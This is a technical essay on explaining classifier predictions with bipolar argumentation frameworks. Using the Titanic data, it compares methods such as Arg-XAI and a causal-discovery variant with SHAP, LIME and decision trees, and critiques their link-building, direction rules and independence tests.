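# Explaining classifier predictions with bipolar argumentation frameworks, compared with SHAP, LIME and decision trees

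## What is being explained, and what an argumentation framework is

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed list of classes. People train classifiers on past cases to sort loan applications, medical scans or e-mail, and many of the resulting programs are too complicated to understand by reading them. Researchers in explainable AI look for ways to give people the reasons behind such programs' outputs. One branch of the field uses ideas from formal argumentation, the mathematical study of which arguments can be accepted when others count against them.

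The Titanic passenger list is a common practice dataset. It gives the sex, age, ticket class, fare and a few other facts for each of 891 passengers, and whether they survived. Suppose someone trains a classifier on it and then enters a 30-year-old woman who travelled first class on a fare of £50. The classifier outputs "survived", and we want to explain why it outputs this class rather than "died".

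An argumentative answer is roughly that being female and holding a first-class ticket both count in favour of survival, and that a fare of that size is associated with first class. Being male or travelling third class would count against survival, but both conflict with the facts about her. The arguments for "survived" are therefore consistent with each other and counter each argument against it.

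This follows the interpretation in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) of a set of arguments that its method computed from the Titanic data. The method also produced a rival set for "died", in which the passenger was male, travelled in third class and paid a fare below 7.133.

### The output, and two demands on an explanation

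A feature is one of the facts a classifier takes as input. When the explanation is a graph, a feature argument is a node that stands for one value or value range of a feature, such as "sex = female", and a class argument is a node that stands for one possible output, such as "survived". Many classifiers compute a probability for each class, say 0.93 for "survived", and then output the class with the highest probability. An explanation could address either the probability or the class, and a set of arguments explains the class.

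A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, while a global explanation describes how the classifier behaves across all inputs. Salgado and colleagues say their method gives both, with the sets of arguments as the local part. Calling these sets local seems generous, because both come from one graph for the whole passenger list, and the computation did not use any single passenger as input. The sets for "survived" and "died" both contain "age under 6.5", for example, which does not fit a woman of 30.

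The methods compared with argumentation here are better known. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to give each feature a positive or negative share of the prediction. LIME fits a simple weighted model to the classifier's outputs for inputs similar to the one being explained, and presents the weights as the explanation. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes/no tests, and pruning cuts it back to a size that a person can follow.

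Any of these can fail by being unfaithful or by being hard to read. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the classifier itself does. Readability is how easily a person can understand the explanation and use it correctly. In *A Little of That Human Touch*, Rago counts faithfulness among the machine-centred measures, which researchers mostly compute from datasets, and comprehension and trust among the human-centred ones, which are more elusive and often subjective.

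Faithfulness and readability do not guarantee each other. A printout of every weight in a neural network is perfectly faithful, but nobody can read it. Salgado and colleagues raise the worry that a skin cancer classifier might react to text on the medical images. Explaining such a classifier's predictions by the colour and outline of the mole would be readable but false. This second failure is arguably worse, because the reader has no way to notice it. It is also the one to watch for with argument graphs. Salgado and colleagues build theirs from statistics of the passenger data, without querying a classifier, and leave measuring faithfulness to future work.

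The case for argumentation has rested mostly on readability. In the 2021 survey *Argumentative XAI*, Čyras and colleagues wrote that the dialectical nature of argumentative models, their back-and-forth of objection and reply, appears to match what people want from an explanation. Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos (2021), in *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence*, add that argumentation can show step by step how a system reaches a decision. For psychological support, Rago cites Mercier and Sperber, who hold that all human reasoning is argumentative, and Antaki and Leudar, who found that most statements people make when explaining something are argumentative too. Lawyers and doctors are the usual examples, since both routinely weigh evidence for and against a conclusion.

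A more practical argument is that showing people the evidence for and against each option might make them weigh it. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who received a recommendation with its justification either relied on it too heavily or dismissed it, without much thought in either case.

All of this is reason to expect that arguments will suit readers, but it doesn't establish that they do. Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, reviewed work that combines the two fields and described the lack of user studies supporting the presumed benefits as a crucial gap.

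### Graphs of attack

The formal theory starts with Dung's 1995 paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted to make precise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In the opening example, two people from countries at war argue over why negotiations failed. The first blames the second's government for not recognising the first's. The second replies that the non-recognition is mutual, and the two arguments cancel out. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. The second has no reply, so both of the first speaker's arguments stand and the second speaker's is defeated.

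An argumentation framework (AF) represents an exchange of arguments as a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a set of ordered pairs from A. If (x, y) is in R, then x attacks y, meaning that x counts against y. The framework records only which arguments attack which, and leaves out their content.

Here is a small framework for the Titanic passenger, with four arguments: "first class", "third class", "survived" and "died".

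- "First class" attacks "third class". The attack runs one way only, because her ticket settles the matter.
- "Third class" attacks "survived".
- "Survived" and "died" attack each other.

Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin work through a graph of exactly this shape in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, using only letters for the arguments. The task is to find the sets of arguments that a person could reasonably accept together. Such a set is called an extension, and the rule that picks it out is called a semantics.

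The weakest requirement is that a set be conflict-free, meaning that no member attacks another member or itself. For example, {third class, died} is conflict-free, but {survived, died} is not.

An admissible set is conflict-free and defends its members, meaning that whenever an argument attacks one of them, some member of the set attacks that argument. The set {third class, died} is not admissible because "first class" attacks "third class" and neither member attacks "first class". The set {survived} is not admissible either, because "survived" attacks "died" back but does not attack "third class". Adding "first class", which attacks "third class", gives the admissible set {first class, survived}. The set {died} is admissible by itself because its only attacker is "survived", which "died" attacks back.

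Labels are another way to write this down. Given an admissible set, its members get the label *in*, the arguments it attacks get the label *out*, and whatever remains is *undecided*. The *in* and *out* arguments together make up the range of the set. For a set S,

range(S) = S ∪ {x : some member of S attacks x}.

Three stricter rules then differ in what they maximise.

- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
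- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so that nothing stays undecided.
- A semi-stable extension is an admissible set whose range cannot be enlarged by choosing another admissible set. To enlarge a range means to cover everything in it and something more, and a higher count of different arguments is not enough.

The passenger's framework has five admissible sets, counting the empty one.

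| In | Out | Undecided | Preferred, stable and semi-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (nothing) | all four | no |
| first class | third class | survived, died | no |
| died | survived | first class, third class | no |
| first class, survived | third class, died | (nothing) | yes, all three |
| first class, died | third class, survived | (nothing) | yes, all three |

The three rules agree on this graph but differ on some others, such as a ring of three arguments in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. Each argument attacks the only one that could defend it, so only the empty set is admissible. The empty set is therefore both preferred and semi-stable, which leaves all three arguments undecided, and there is no stable extension.

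Caminada's *Semi-Stable Semantics* gives an example in which the stable rule produces no extension. A attacks itself and C, B attacks C, and C attacks D. Nothing attacks B, so B is *in*, C is *out*, and D is *in*. A cannot be *in* because it attacks itself, and it cannot be *out* because no other argument attacks it. The stable rule allows no undecided arguments, so A alone leaves the framework without an extension. The semi-stable rule gives {B, D} and leaves A undecided. The stable rule fails in the same way even when the self-attacking argument has no link to the rest of the graph, which is hard to defend if the aim is to explain something.

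A slightly larger graph from Caminada, with five arguments, shows the difference between preferred and semi-stable extensions. A and B attack each other, B attacks C, C attacks D, D attacks E, and E attacks C. Both {A} and {B, D} are preferred. Only {B, D} is semi-stable, because it accepts or rejects every argument, while {A} leaves C, D and E undecided.

Every stable extension is semi-stable, and every semi-stable extension is preferred. If a framework has stable extensions, they are its only semi-stable extensions. Caminada credits the idea behind semi-stable extensions to Bart Verheij, who published an equivalent notion in 1996 that received little notice. Caminada and Verheij point out in *On the Existence of Semi-Stable Extensions* that every finite framework has a semi-stable extension but an infinite one may not. This hardly matters for classifiers, since a dataset with finitely many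 features and value ranges yields finitely many arguments.

### Adding support

In the table, {first class, died} is just as acceptable as {first class, survived}. "First class" defends "survived" by attacking "third class", but this only removes an objection to survival. An AF cannot express that being in first class is a reason for survival.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, introduced the bipolar argumentation framework (BAF), which has a set of arguments and two relations on it, attack and support. Support means that one argument counts in favour of another. Rago reports that user studies by Polberg and Hunter found that people treat support as different from an attack on an attacker.

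We can see what support does by adding one support link to the passenger's graph, from "first class" to "survived". One standard way of combining support and attack is the supported attack, in which x counts as attacking z if x supports y and y attacks z. "First class" supports "survived", and "survived" attacks "died", so "first class" now attacks "died". Nothing attacks "first class", so "died" is *out*. Both attackers of "survived" are then *out*, and {first class, survived} is the only preferred, stable or semi-stable extension left, so we can now use the graph to answer "why this class?".

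How far we can rely on that answer depends on what support means, which is less settled in the literature than what attack means. In *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013) write that support has no single interpretation, and they compare three. Under deductive support, when x supports y, anyone who accepts x must also accept y. Under necessary support, one can accept y only if one also accepts x. Under evidential support, some arguments stand on their own, and every other argument needs a chain of support that starts from one of these.

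None of these interpretations of support obviously fits a classifier's features. If the link from "first class" to "survived" were deductive, every first-class passenger on the Titanic would have lived, and if it were necessary, nobody in third class would have. Neither is true. The data show a tendency, which a yes-or-no link represents only crudely.

### Sets or strengths

Quantitative frameworks deal with tendencies by putting numbers on the graph. In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, each argument starts with a score, usually between 0 and 1. A formula called a gradual semantics then computes the argument's final strength from that score and the strengths of its supporters and attackers. Some versions also weight the links. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, mention image recognition and recommendation systems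 among the applications.

Yin and colleagues give a medical example in which symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, and every link has the full weight of 1. A formula called O-QuAD gives antiviral therapy a final strength of 0.40, antibiotics 0.40 and a bronchodilator 0.31. Under this formula, more evidence for a treatment can never lower its rank.

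The result is a ranking rather than an extension. A doctor cannot tell from the two scores of 0.40 whether antivirals and antibiotics belong to one coherent case or to two rival ones, which an extension would show. But an extension that contains both "sex = female" and "first class" does not show which mattered more to the output, or by how much, as SHAP and LIME do.

Researchers have used both extensions and gradual semantics. In the literature that Rago and colleagues reviewed, the most popular rules were preferred extensions and the more cautious grounded extension, which contains only the arguments that every reasonable position must include. Gradual semantics were also frequent, and quantitative frameworks were especially prominent in work on neural networks. A technical reason for this is that one gradual semantics corresponds directly to the multi-layer perceptron, a basic type of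 neural network. Such a network already consists of nodes with numbers on them and weighted links between them, so strengths carry over largely unchanged. Extensions would first need a cut-off to decide which links count as attack or support.

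## Turning features into arguments joined by support and attack

In the small graph for the Titanic passenger, we drew the support link from "first class" to "survived" by hand. Two published methods derive such links from a dataset. Bistarelli, Mancinelli and colleagues first presented their tool Arg-XAI in 2022 and describe it in a 2023 paper, *Arg-XAI*. The 2026 method of Salgado and colleagues is inspired by Arg-XAI and adds causal discovery, a family of statistical techniques for inferring cause and effect from observation alone.

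Both methods need only a table of past cases, not the classifier. Here the table has one row per passenger and a column for whether that passenger survived. We call a framework made this way a data-built framework.

### One node for each value

An argument must be something that is true or false of a person, such as "age under 6.5" rather than "age". Both methods therefore replace each feature with yes/no columns, and each column becomes a feature argument. This is easy for categorical features. "Sex" becomes "female" and "male", and ticket class becomes "first class", "second class" and "third class".

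Numerical features need cutting into ranges first, since a node for every fare that anyone paid would make the graph unusable. Both methods choose the cuts by entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are within a group. If a share p of a group survived, the entropy of the group is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when everyone in the group had the same fate and 1 when exactly half survived. The best cut gives the lowest average entropy across its two sides, weighted by the number of people on each side. Salgado and colleagues describe this as maximising information gain, the drop in entropy produced by the cut.

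Ticket class is a simple example if we treat it as a number, because there are only two places to cut. The entropy of the whole passenger list is 0.961. Cutting between first and second class lowers the average entropy to 0.903, and cutting between second and third class lowers it to 0.885. The second cut lowers it more, so the algorithm would group first and second class together.

On the real numerical features, both methods separate fares at about 10.48, but Arg-XAI has a node for ages under 0.96, while Salgado and colleagues have one for ages under 6.5. In the 891-passenger file, only 7 people have a recorded age under 0.96, compared with 47 under 6.5. The two methods may have used different records, however. Bistarelli and colleagues list ages from 0.17 to 76, whereas the documentation of pandas, a Python library for data analysis, gives 0.42 to 80 for the 891-passenger file.

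Arg-XAI's Titanic graph has 26 arguments, while the graph of Salgado and colleagues has 17. Both papers list the same seven features, so Arg-XAI must divide them more finely. Salgado and colleagues also get 17 arguments on the Pima Indians Diabetes data, which contains eight medical measurements for each of 768 women. Two ranges for each measurement make 16 arguments, and the diagnosis is the 17th. Both of their graphs later grow to 18 arguments, presumably because the outcome argument is split into one for each class, such as "survived" and "died".

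### The sign of a correlation

The next step is to decide which nodes support or attack each other. Both methods begin with a fixed rule that two values of the same feature attack each other with a weight of −1, the strongest possible attack. This stops "female" and "male", or two age ranges, from appearing in the same extension.

For the other pairs, the methods calculate a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The link is a support if the correlation is positive and an attack if it is negative, and its weight is the size of the correlation. Salgado and colleagues use the Pearson correlation. Arg-XAI also offers Kendall and Spearman, but the choice makes no difference here because all three give the same value for a pair of yes/no columns.

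For example, we can build a graph with six arguments: "female", "male", "first class", "third class", "survived" and "died". We only need counts from the passenger file, which Soni's *Understanding frequency tables* gives in full.

| | Passengers | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 314 | 233 | 81 |
| Men | 577 | 109 | 468 |
| First class | 216 | 136 | 80 |
| Third class | 491 | 119 | 372 |
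| Everyone | 891 | 342 | 549 |

The remaining 184 passengers travelled second class, and 87 of them survived. The pandas documentation has the same class totals, and its survival rates of 74.2% for women and 18.9% for men match the counts.

If sex had nothing to do with survival, we would expect about 314 × 342 / 891 ≈ 121 women to survive. In fact 233 did. The Pearson correlation turns this kind of surplus into a number between −1 and 1. For two yes/no columns X and Y it is

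r = (n·n_XY − n_X·n_Y) / √(n_X (n − n_X) · n_Y (n − n_Y)),

where n is the number of passengers, n_X and n_Y are the numbers for whom X and Y are true, and n_XY is the number for whom both are. For "female" and "survived" this gives

r = (891 × 233 − 314 × 342) / √(314 × 577 × 342 × 549) = 100,215 / 184,439 ≈ 0.54.

So "female" and "survived" support each other with a weight of 0.54. The links between sex and class also depend on the number of women in first class (94) and third class (144). This gives the following correlations between different features.

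| | Survived | Died | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.54 | −0.54 | | |
| Male | −0.54 | +0.54 | | |
| First class | +0.29 | −0.29 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Third class | −0.32 | +0.32 | −0.14 | +0.14 |

The fixed rule adds three attacks of weight −1, between "female" and "male", between "first class" and "third class", and between "survived" and "died". The six arguments form 15 pairs, of which 6 are supports and 9 are attacks.

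Some links in this graph repeat the same information. Everyone in the file is either male or female and either survived or died, so "female supports survived", "male supports died", "female attacks died" and "male attacks survived" all express one fact. The twelve correlations in the table have only five different magnitudes.

The weight of −1 between "first class" and "third class" is also set by a rule rather than measured, because nobody can hold both tickets. Their actual correlation is −0.63, since a passenger with neither ticket could be in second class. In the diabetes graph, eight measurements with two ranges each produce eight such attacks, so at most five of the 13 attacks that Salgado and colleagues report can come from correlations.

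### Dropping weak links

Almost any two columns have some correlation, so without a cut-off nearly every argument would be linked to every other. On the Titanic data, Bistarelli and colleagues use a correlation threshold of 0.17. They introduce it as the value a pair must reach before the tool removes one of its two opposite links, a step that concerns the direction of links. But the procedure must also remove both links from weakly correlated pairs, because the 26 arguments form 325 pairs and the graph has only 179 links (131 attacks and 48 supports), which leaves at least 146 pairs unlinked. The same threshold probably determines which pairs these are.

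Here is what happens to our six arguments if we drop every pair whose correlation is smaller in size than the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Pairs that lose their link | Supports | Attacks | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 6 | 9 | yes |
| 0.12 | first class with sex | 5 | 8 | yes |
| 0.17 | both ticket classes with sex | 4 | 7 | yes |
| 0.30 | also first class with the outcome | 3 | 6 | yes |
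| 0.35 | also third class with the outcome | 2 | 5 | no |

At 0.17, the four links between sex and ticket class disappear, since their correlations are only about 0.10 and 0.14 in size. "Female" and "first class" are then separate reasons for "survived". This graph is easier to read, and the worked example will use it.

At a cut-off of 0.30, "first class" loses its support link to "survived" and can defend it only by attacking "third class". At 0.35, ticket class has no connection to the outcome. A fairly small change in the cut-off can therefore remove one of the two reasons we would give the passenger.

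Arg-XAI helps users choose thresholds by finding the lowest ones that keep the graph connected, so that the explanation can depend on all the selected features. This is a puzzling way to drop weak links. Lowering a threshold can only add links, so if any threshold keeps the graph connected, zero does too. It would make more sense to look for the highest threshold that works, which is about 0.32 for our six arguments. The value 0.17 comes from a graph with 26 arguments, and there is no particular reason to use it for ours.

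Salgado and colleagues apply a stricter filter before the cut-off, an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference (FCI). FCI starts with a link between every two columns and removes the link if the two are independent, either outright or once other columns are held fixed. Suppose that passengers who boarded at Cherbourg survived more often only because more of them had first-class tickets. Among passengers of the same class, the port would then make no difference to survival, so FCI would remove the link between port and survival, while a filter based on plain correlation would keep it.

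The independence test has to invert a covariance matrix, which is impossible when yes/no columns such as "female" and "male" always add up to 1. Salgado and colleagues therefore run FCI twice, leaving out the first value of each categorical feature in one run and the last value in the other, and then merge the two graphs.

The rule for merging the two runs is also a choice. *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026), an earlier paper on this step alone, keeps a link if it appears in either run and leaves it undirected if the runs disagree about its direction. The later method drops a link when the runs disagree about its direction. Both papers report 15 positive and 17 negative links for the Titanic data, so the change seems to have made no difference there.

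After the merge, the later method also drops correlations below 0.05. This probably removes very little on the Titanic data. The independence test uses a significance level of 0.01, so with 891 passengers, two columns need a correlation of almost 0.09 to be judged dependent, even when nothing else is held fixed. Most of the filtering must therefore happen in FCI. The resulting graph has about two links per argument, compared with about seven in Arg-XAI's.

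### Choosing the bins and the features

The graph also depends on settings other than the cut-off. In the earlier paper, Salgado and colleagues list as a limitation that the choice of bins affects the structure their method finds. They leave it to future work to check how much the structure depends on the significance level.

Ticket class shows how the choice of bins can affect the arguments. As its own node, "second class" has a correlation of only 0.09 with survival, so a cut-off of 0.17 would remove its link to the outcome. If we follow the entropy calculation and merge it with first class, the new node "first or second class" has a correlation of 0.32. A second-class ticket, which gave no argument for survival before the merge, now gives a fairly strong one, although the data haven't changed.

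Our six arguments do not include "second class", but the 184 second-class passengers still count in the correlations. Removing them from the file would raise the correlation between "first class" and "survived" from 0.29 to 0.37, because we would then be comparing first class with third class alone instead of with second and third class together.

In Arg-XAI, users select the features that go into the explanation. Selecting only a few keeps the graph small and readable, but users can accidentally leave out an important one. Someone who selected only ticket class and fare would get a graph that explains survival by those two features and doesn't show that sex mattered more than either, even though a classifier trained on the full table could still be using sex.

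These choices are more of a concern because Salgado and colleagues have no correct graph to compare their results with for either dataset. They recommend treating their explanations as plausible hypotheses about why predictions arise. Stating the bins, the cut-off and the selected features next to the graph would help readers who see only the finished graph.

### Association in the data and influence on the classifier

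Even with well-chosen settings, a pairwise correlation only measures how often two things occur together in the data. For example, some of the association between ticket class and survival is due to sex, because women made up 44% of first class but only 29% of third. The survival rates of the two classes differ by 39 percentage points, but the difference would be about 32 points if both had the same proportion of women as the whole ship. FCI determines whether a link stays but does not adjust its weight, which is still the plain correlation.

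A single link also has to stand for everyone. "Third class" attacks "survived", yet half of the women in third class survived, which is well above the overall rate of 38%. (Joint effects like this are a problem for faithfulness in their own right.)

The more serious difficulty is that the graph leaves out the classifier. For example, one very simple classifier for the Titanic data could predict "survived" for every woman and "died" for every man, which is right for 701 of the 891 passengers (79%). Another could predict "survived" for everyone in first class and "died" for everyone else, which is right for 605 (68%).

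Both classifiers output "survived" for our first-class woman, and both methods would explain the two outputs with the same graph, in which "female" and "first class" each support "survived". But her ticket class doesn't affect the first classifier's output, and her sex doesn't affect the second's. So one of the graph's two reasons is false for each classifier, and the graph doesn't show which.

Bistarelli and colleagues' procedure does not use the model to build the graph. It therefore makes no assumptions about the learning algorithm and works with existing models without adjustment, which they present as an advantage.

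A framework built from the data will often be roughly right about an accurate classifier, which has probably picked up the strongest associations in its training data. For example, it is hard to predict survival on the Titanic well without using sex. People often want an explanation, though, because they suspect that a classifier has learned something it shouldn't have. A graph of the data can show which associations were there to be learned, but it cannot confirm or rule out that the classifier learned them.

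*On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) proposes a condition for faithful links, called reinforcement. Roughly, a supporter of a class should increase the classifier's confidence in that class, and an attacker should decrease it. The support link from "first class" to "survived" would fail this condition for the classifier that uses only sex, because changing the ticket doesn't change its output. Checking this requires a few queries to the classifier, since correlations in the passenger file can't show how its output changes.

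## Deciding which way each link points

The correlation between two arguments is the same in both directions, so each of the 11 links in our six-argument graph currently runs both ways. For example, "survived" supports "female" and attacks "male". This is odd in an explanation, because it lets us defend the claim that a passenger was a woman by pointing out that she survived.

Both methods therefore add a step that chooses each link's direction. Arg-XAI compares two probabilities, and the 2026 method uses causal discovery.

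### Arg-XAI's rule

Bistarelli and colleagues want a link's direction to reflect causality. Their rule compares two conditional probabilities, P(A|B) and P(B|A), where P(A|B) is the share of cases with B that also have A. If P(A|B) is greater, the tool keeps the link from A to B and removes the one from B to A.

A percentage threshold stops the tool from acting on small differences. If A is true of m records and B is true of n, the tool removes the link from B to A only if n is less than the chosen percentage of m. In the paper's example, A is true of 507 records, B is true of 117, and the threshold is 30%. Since 30% of 507 is 152, which is more than 117, the tool removes the link from B to A.

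The overlap between A and B plays no part in this example, and it plays no part in the general rule either. Write n_A and n_B for the number of records with A and with B, and n_AB for the number with both. Then

P(A|B) = n_AB / n_B and P(B|A) = n_AB / n_A.

Both fractions have the same numerator, n_AB, so if A and B ever occur together, P(A|B) is greater than P(B|A) exactly when n_A is greater than n_B. The rule therefore points each link from the more common argument to the rarer one. It cannot detect causes, because n_AB, the only number that depends on how A and B are related, cancels out. For example, measles causes fever, but fever is more common, so the link would point from fever to measles.

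Our six arguments, from most to least common, are "male" (577), "died" (549), "third class" (491), "survived" (342), "female" (314) and "first class" (216). Without a percentage threshold, every link between a feature and an outcome would point from the more common argument to the less common one. "Male" would support "died", but "survived" would support "female", although both links reflect the same fact about sex and survival. Only three of the eight links would point to an outcome.

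With the 30% threshold, the rule removes nothing, because 30% of 577 is 173 and the smallest count is 216. The threshold would have to rise to about 40% before any link lost a direction. The rule would first remove the attack from "first class" on "died" but keep the reverse attack.

### Directions from patterns of independence

Causal discovery uses the relationships between columns, because different causal arrangements leave different patterns of independence in the data. If X and Y are each linked to Z but not to each other, there are four ways to draw the arrows.

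| Arrangement | X and Y overall | X and Y among cases with the same Z |
|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | dependent | independent |
| X ← Z ← Y | dependent | independent |
| X ← Z → Y | dependent | independent |
| X → Z ← Y | independent | dependent |

The last arrangement is a collider. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. The two faults are unrelated in general, but if a car won't start and we find that its tank is full, a flat battery becomes more likely.

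Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that no independence test can tell the first three arrangements apart. Only the collider has a distinct pattern of independences, so these algorithms assign their first arrows at colliders.

The basic algorithm is PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works as follows.

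1. Link every pair of columns.
2. Remove the link between X and Y if they are independent, as in FCI, and record the other columns held fixed as their separating set. The algorithm tries the empty set first, then single columns, then pairs, and so on.
3. Find each chain X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no link. If Z is not in their separating set, point both arrows at Z.
4. Give a direction to any other link for which the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

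Links that these steps cannot settle stay undirected.

PC assumes that the data include every common cause of any two columns. FCI, the algorithm that Salgado and colleagues use, drops this assumption. It runs extra independence tests to remove links that could be due to a hidden cause, and it uses more kinds of arrow. A → B means that A causes B, perhaps through other columns. A ↔ B means that neither causes the other and they share a hidden cause. A o→ B means that B does not cause A, but the data cannot show whether A causes B, the two share a hidden cause, or both. FCI produces a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal structures that would produce the same independences.

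Support and attack links have no equivalent of circles and double-headed arrows. The merging rule of Salgado and colleagues covers only plain arrows from A to B or from B to A, so it is unclear what happens to the other marks. A double-headed arrow between port and survival would mean that the port made no difference to survival, and turning it into a support link would lose this information.

### Two runs and a vote

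The method runs FCI twice, leaving out the first value of each categorical feature in one run and the last value in the other. The merged graph includes an arrow only if it appears in more runs than the opposite arrow.

Salgado and colleagues describe this as majority voting, but for most of the links we care about, only one run has a vote. The run that leaves out first values has no column for "first class", so the direction of the link between "first class" and "survived" depends on the other run alone. Similarly, the run that leaves out last values has no column for "third class", and "female" and "male" each appear in only one run. The two runs can give conflicting results only for columns that appear in both, such as "second class".

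The paper presents the consistency of the two Titanic graphs as a sign of robustness, and it reports consistent directions for the diabetes data too. The agreement on the diabetes data is guaranteed. Each measurement has two ranges, so one run has a column for high glucose and the other has a column for low glucose, which is the same column with 0 and 1 swapped. Swapping them changes the sign of a correlation but not its size, and the test uses only the size. The published counts fit this. Without the eight fixed attacks between ranges of the same measurement, the diabetes graph has 18 links, nine from each run.

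The method also makes the outcome an end point, so arrows can lead to "survived" but never away from it. Salgado and colleagues justify this by saying that outcomes do not influence feature values in observational data. That assumption is safe for the Titanic, since surviving changed nobody's ticket class, but less safe in medicine, where a disease often causes the measurements doctors use to detect it. For example, the diabetes graph has an arrow from high glucose to the outcome. A high reading does lead to a diagnosis, but diabetes itself raises glucose.

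### Can the tests support the arrows?

Every arrow that FCI finds depends on the independence tests being right. The method uses Fisher's z-test, which starts from the partial correlation r, the correlation that remains between two columns after a linear adjustment for k others. With n records, the test statistic is

z = √(n − k − 3) · |artanh(r)|.

At a significance level of 0.01, the algorithm treats two columns as dependent if z is above 2.58. If the columns are independent, the test has about a 1% chance of finding them dependent.

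The test treats a partial correlation of zero as independence. Averin and colleagues point out that this holds for normally distributed data but can fail for other kinds. Yes/no columns are not normally distributed. A correlation of zero between two yes/no columns does mean that they are independent, but when the test adjusts for a third column, a partial correlation of zero may not.

We can see this in the passenger file by asking whether "female" and "third class" are independent among people with the same outcome.

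| | Women in third class | Women in the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Among survivors | 72 of 119 (61%) | 161 of 223 (72%) |
| Among those who died | 72 of 372 (19%) | 9 of 177 (5%) |

Sex and third-class travel are clearly dependent within the groups of survivors and non-survivors. Among survivors, third class had a smaller share of women than the other classes, but among those who died it had a much larger share. The partial correlation combines the two groups, so these opposite tendencies almost cancel, leaving r = 0.048 and z = 1.42. Fisher's test would therefore treat the columns as independent. A chi-square test that sums the results from each group gives 24.3, above the threshold of 9.21 for dependence at the same significance level.

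This error would also affect the arrows. Suppose we run PC on only the columns "female", "third class" and "survived". With Fisher's test, PC removes the link between "female" and "third class" and puts "survived" in their separating set. Step 3 then rules out a collider at "survived", so at least one arrow must point away from it, which would make survival a cause of the passenger's sex or ticket class. With the chi-square test, PC keeps all three links and cannot give any of them a direction.

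In this small case, the arrows from sex and ticket class to survival come entirely from the requirement that the outcome be an end point, not from either test. The full run has more columns, and the algorithm might find another separating set first, so this doesn't prove that the published graph contains the same error. But it does mean we shouldn't assume the algorithm found the arrows into "survived" in the data.

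Salgado and colleagues mention that other tests could replace Fisher's, including the G² test, a close relative of chi-square. This would be an improvement, but these tests need a lot of data because they split the records into groups. Six yes/no columns can produce 64 groups, with an average of about 14 passengers in each. For this reason, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) limited the algorithm to four other columns at a time when they used chi-square tests on bird images in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*.

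Binning makes it harder to adjust for a feature. Passengers in the same fare range can have paid very different fares, since one range runs from about £10 to £74. If port is related to survival only through the exact fare, some of that relation will remain within the range, and FCI may keep a link between port and survival that it should remove. The method also chooses the ranges that best separate survivors from victims, then tests for a link with survival on the same passengers. The real rate of false links to the outcome is therefore probably above 1%.

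Another assumption is faithfulness, which means columns are independent only when the causal structure makes them so. It fails if two effects cancel. Suppose X raises Y, which raises Z, but X also lowers Z directly by the same amount. X and Z will look unrelated, although X affects Z in two ways. Exact cancellation should be rare, but Salgado and colleagues acknowledge that approximate cancellation can mislead the tests in samples as small as theirs.

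Sani and colleagues warn that most of these algorithms also have trouble when a value of one feature always implies a value of another, and they assume this never happens. Leaving out one value of each feature makes the matrix invertible but doesn't remove these relations. In the run with columns for "first class" and "second class", being in first class still implies not being in second.

The samples are also modest, with 891 passengers and 768 patients, so the test will miss many weak correlations. Averin and colleagues explain that a missed dependence can do more damage than a false one, because it removes a real link and can also spoil the separating sets that step 3 uses. Spirtes, who co-invented FCI, writes with Ramsey and Andrews in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) that the algorithm's exhaustive testing often leads to missing or extra links and unreliable directions.

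Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data can show how stable the arrows are. Sani and colleagues did this 50 times for their bird images and 100 times for a set of chest X-rays, and counted how often each feature came out as a possible cause. Salgado and colleagues ran FCI once for each encoding, and their earlier paper lists the lack of a quantitative stability assessment as a limitation.

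Salgado and colleagues note that FCI can allow for unmeasured causes but cannot fully recover the structure when they are present. They suggest that social and economic factors missing from the passenger list may have influenced both ticket class and survival, and that diet and exercise may play a similar role in the diabetes data.

The earlier paper calls sex, ticket class and age "central causal drivers" of survival. The later paper is more cautious. It says that the arrows are not confirmed causal directions, and that stronger claims would need experiments or datasets whose true causal graph is known.

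### Causes of survival and causes of the output

Even if we solved all these problems and had the true causal graph of survival on the Titanic, it might not explain the classifier, because the causes of an event can differ from the causes of a program's prediction of it.

Dermatologists sometimes mark suspicious skin with violet ink. In a case that Sani and colleagues cite, researchers found that the ink strongly affected whether a commercial classifier called a mole cancerous. The ink was a cause of the classifier's output, even though it does not cause cancer. The researchers could establish its effect on the output because they had images of the same skin with and without the ink.

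An accurate graph of the Titanic disaster might well have an arrow from ticket class to survival, but that arrow would be wrong in an explanation of a classifier that predicts survival from sex alone.

Sani and colleagues train a classifier and put its predictions, instead of the true outcomes, in a table with features that people can understand. They then run FCI on this table. The only rule they fix in advance is that a prediction cannot cause a feature. The method doesn't require access to the classifier's internals.

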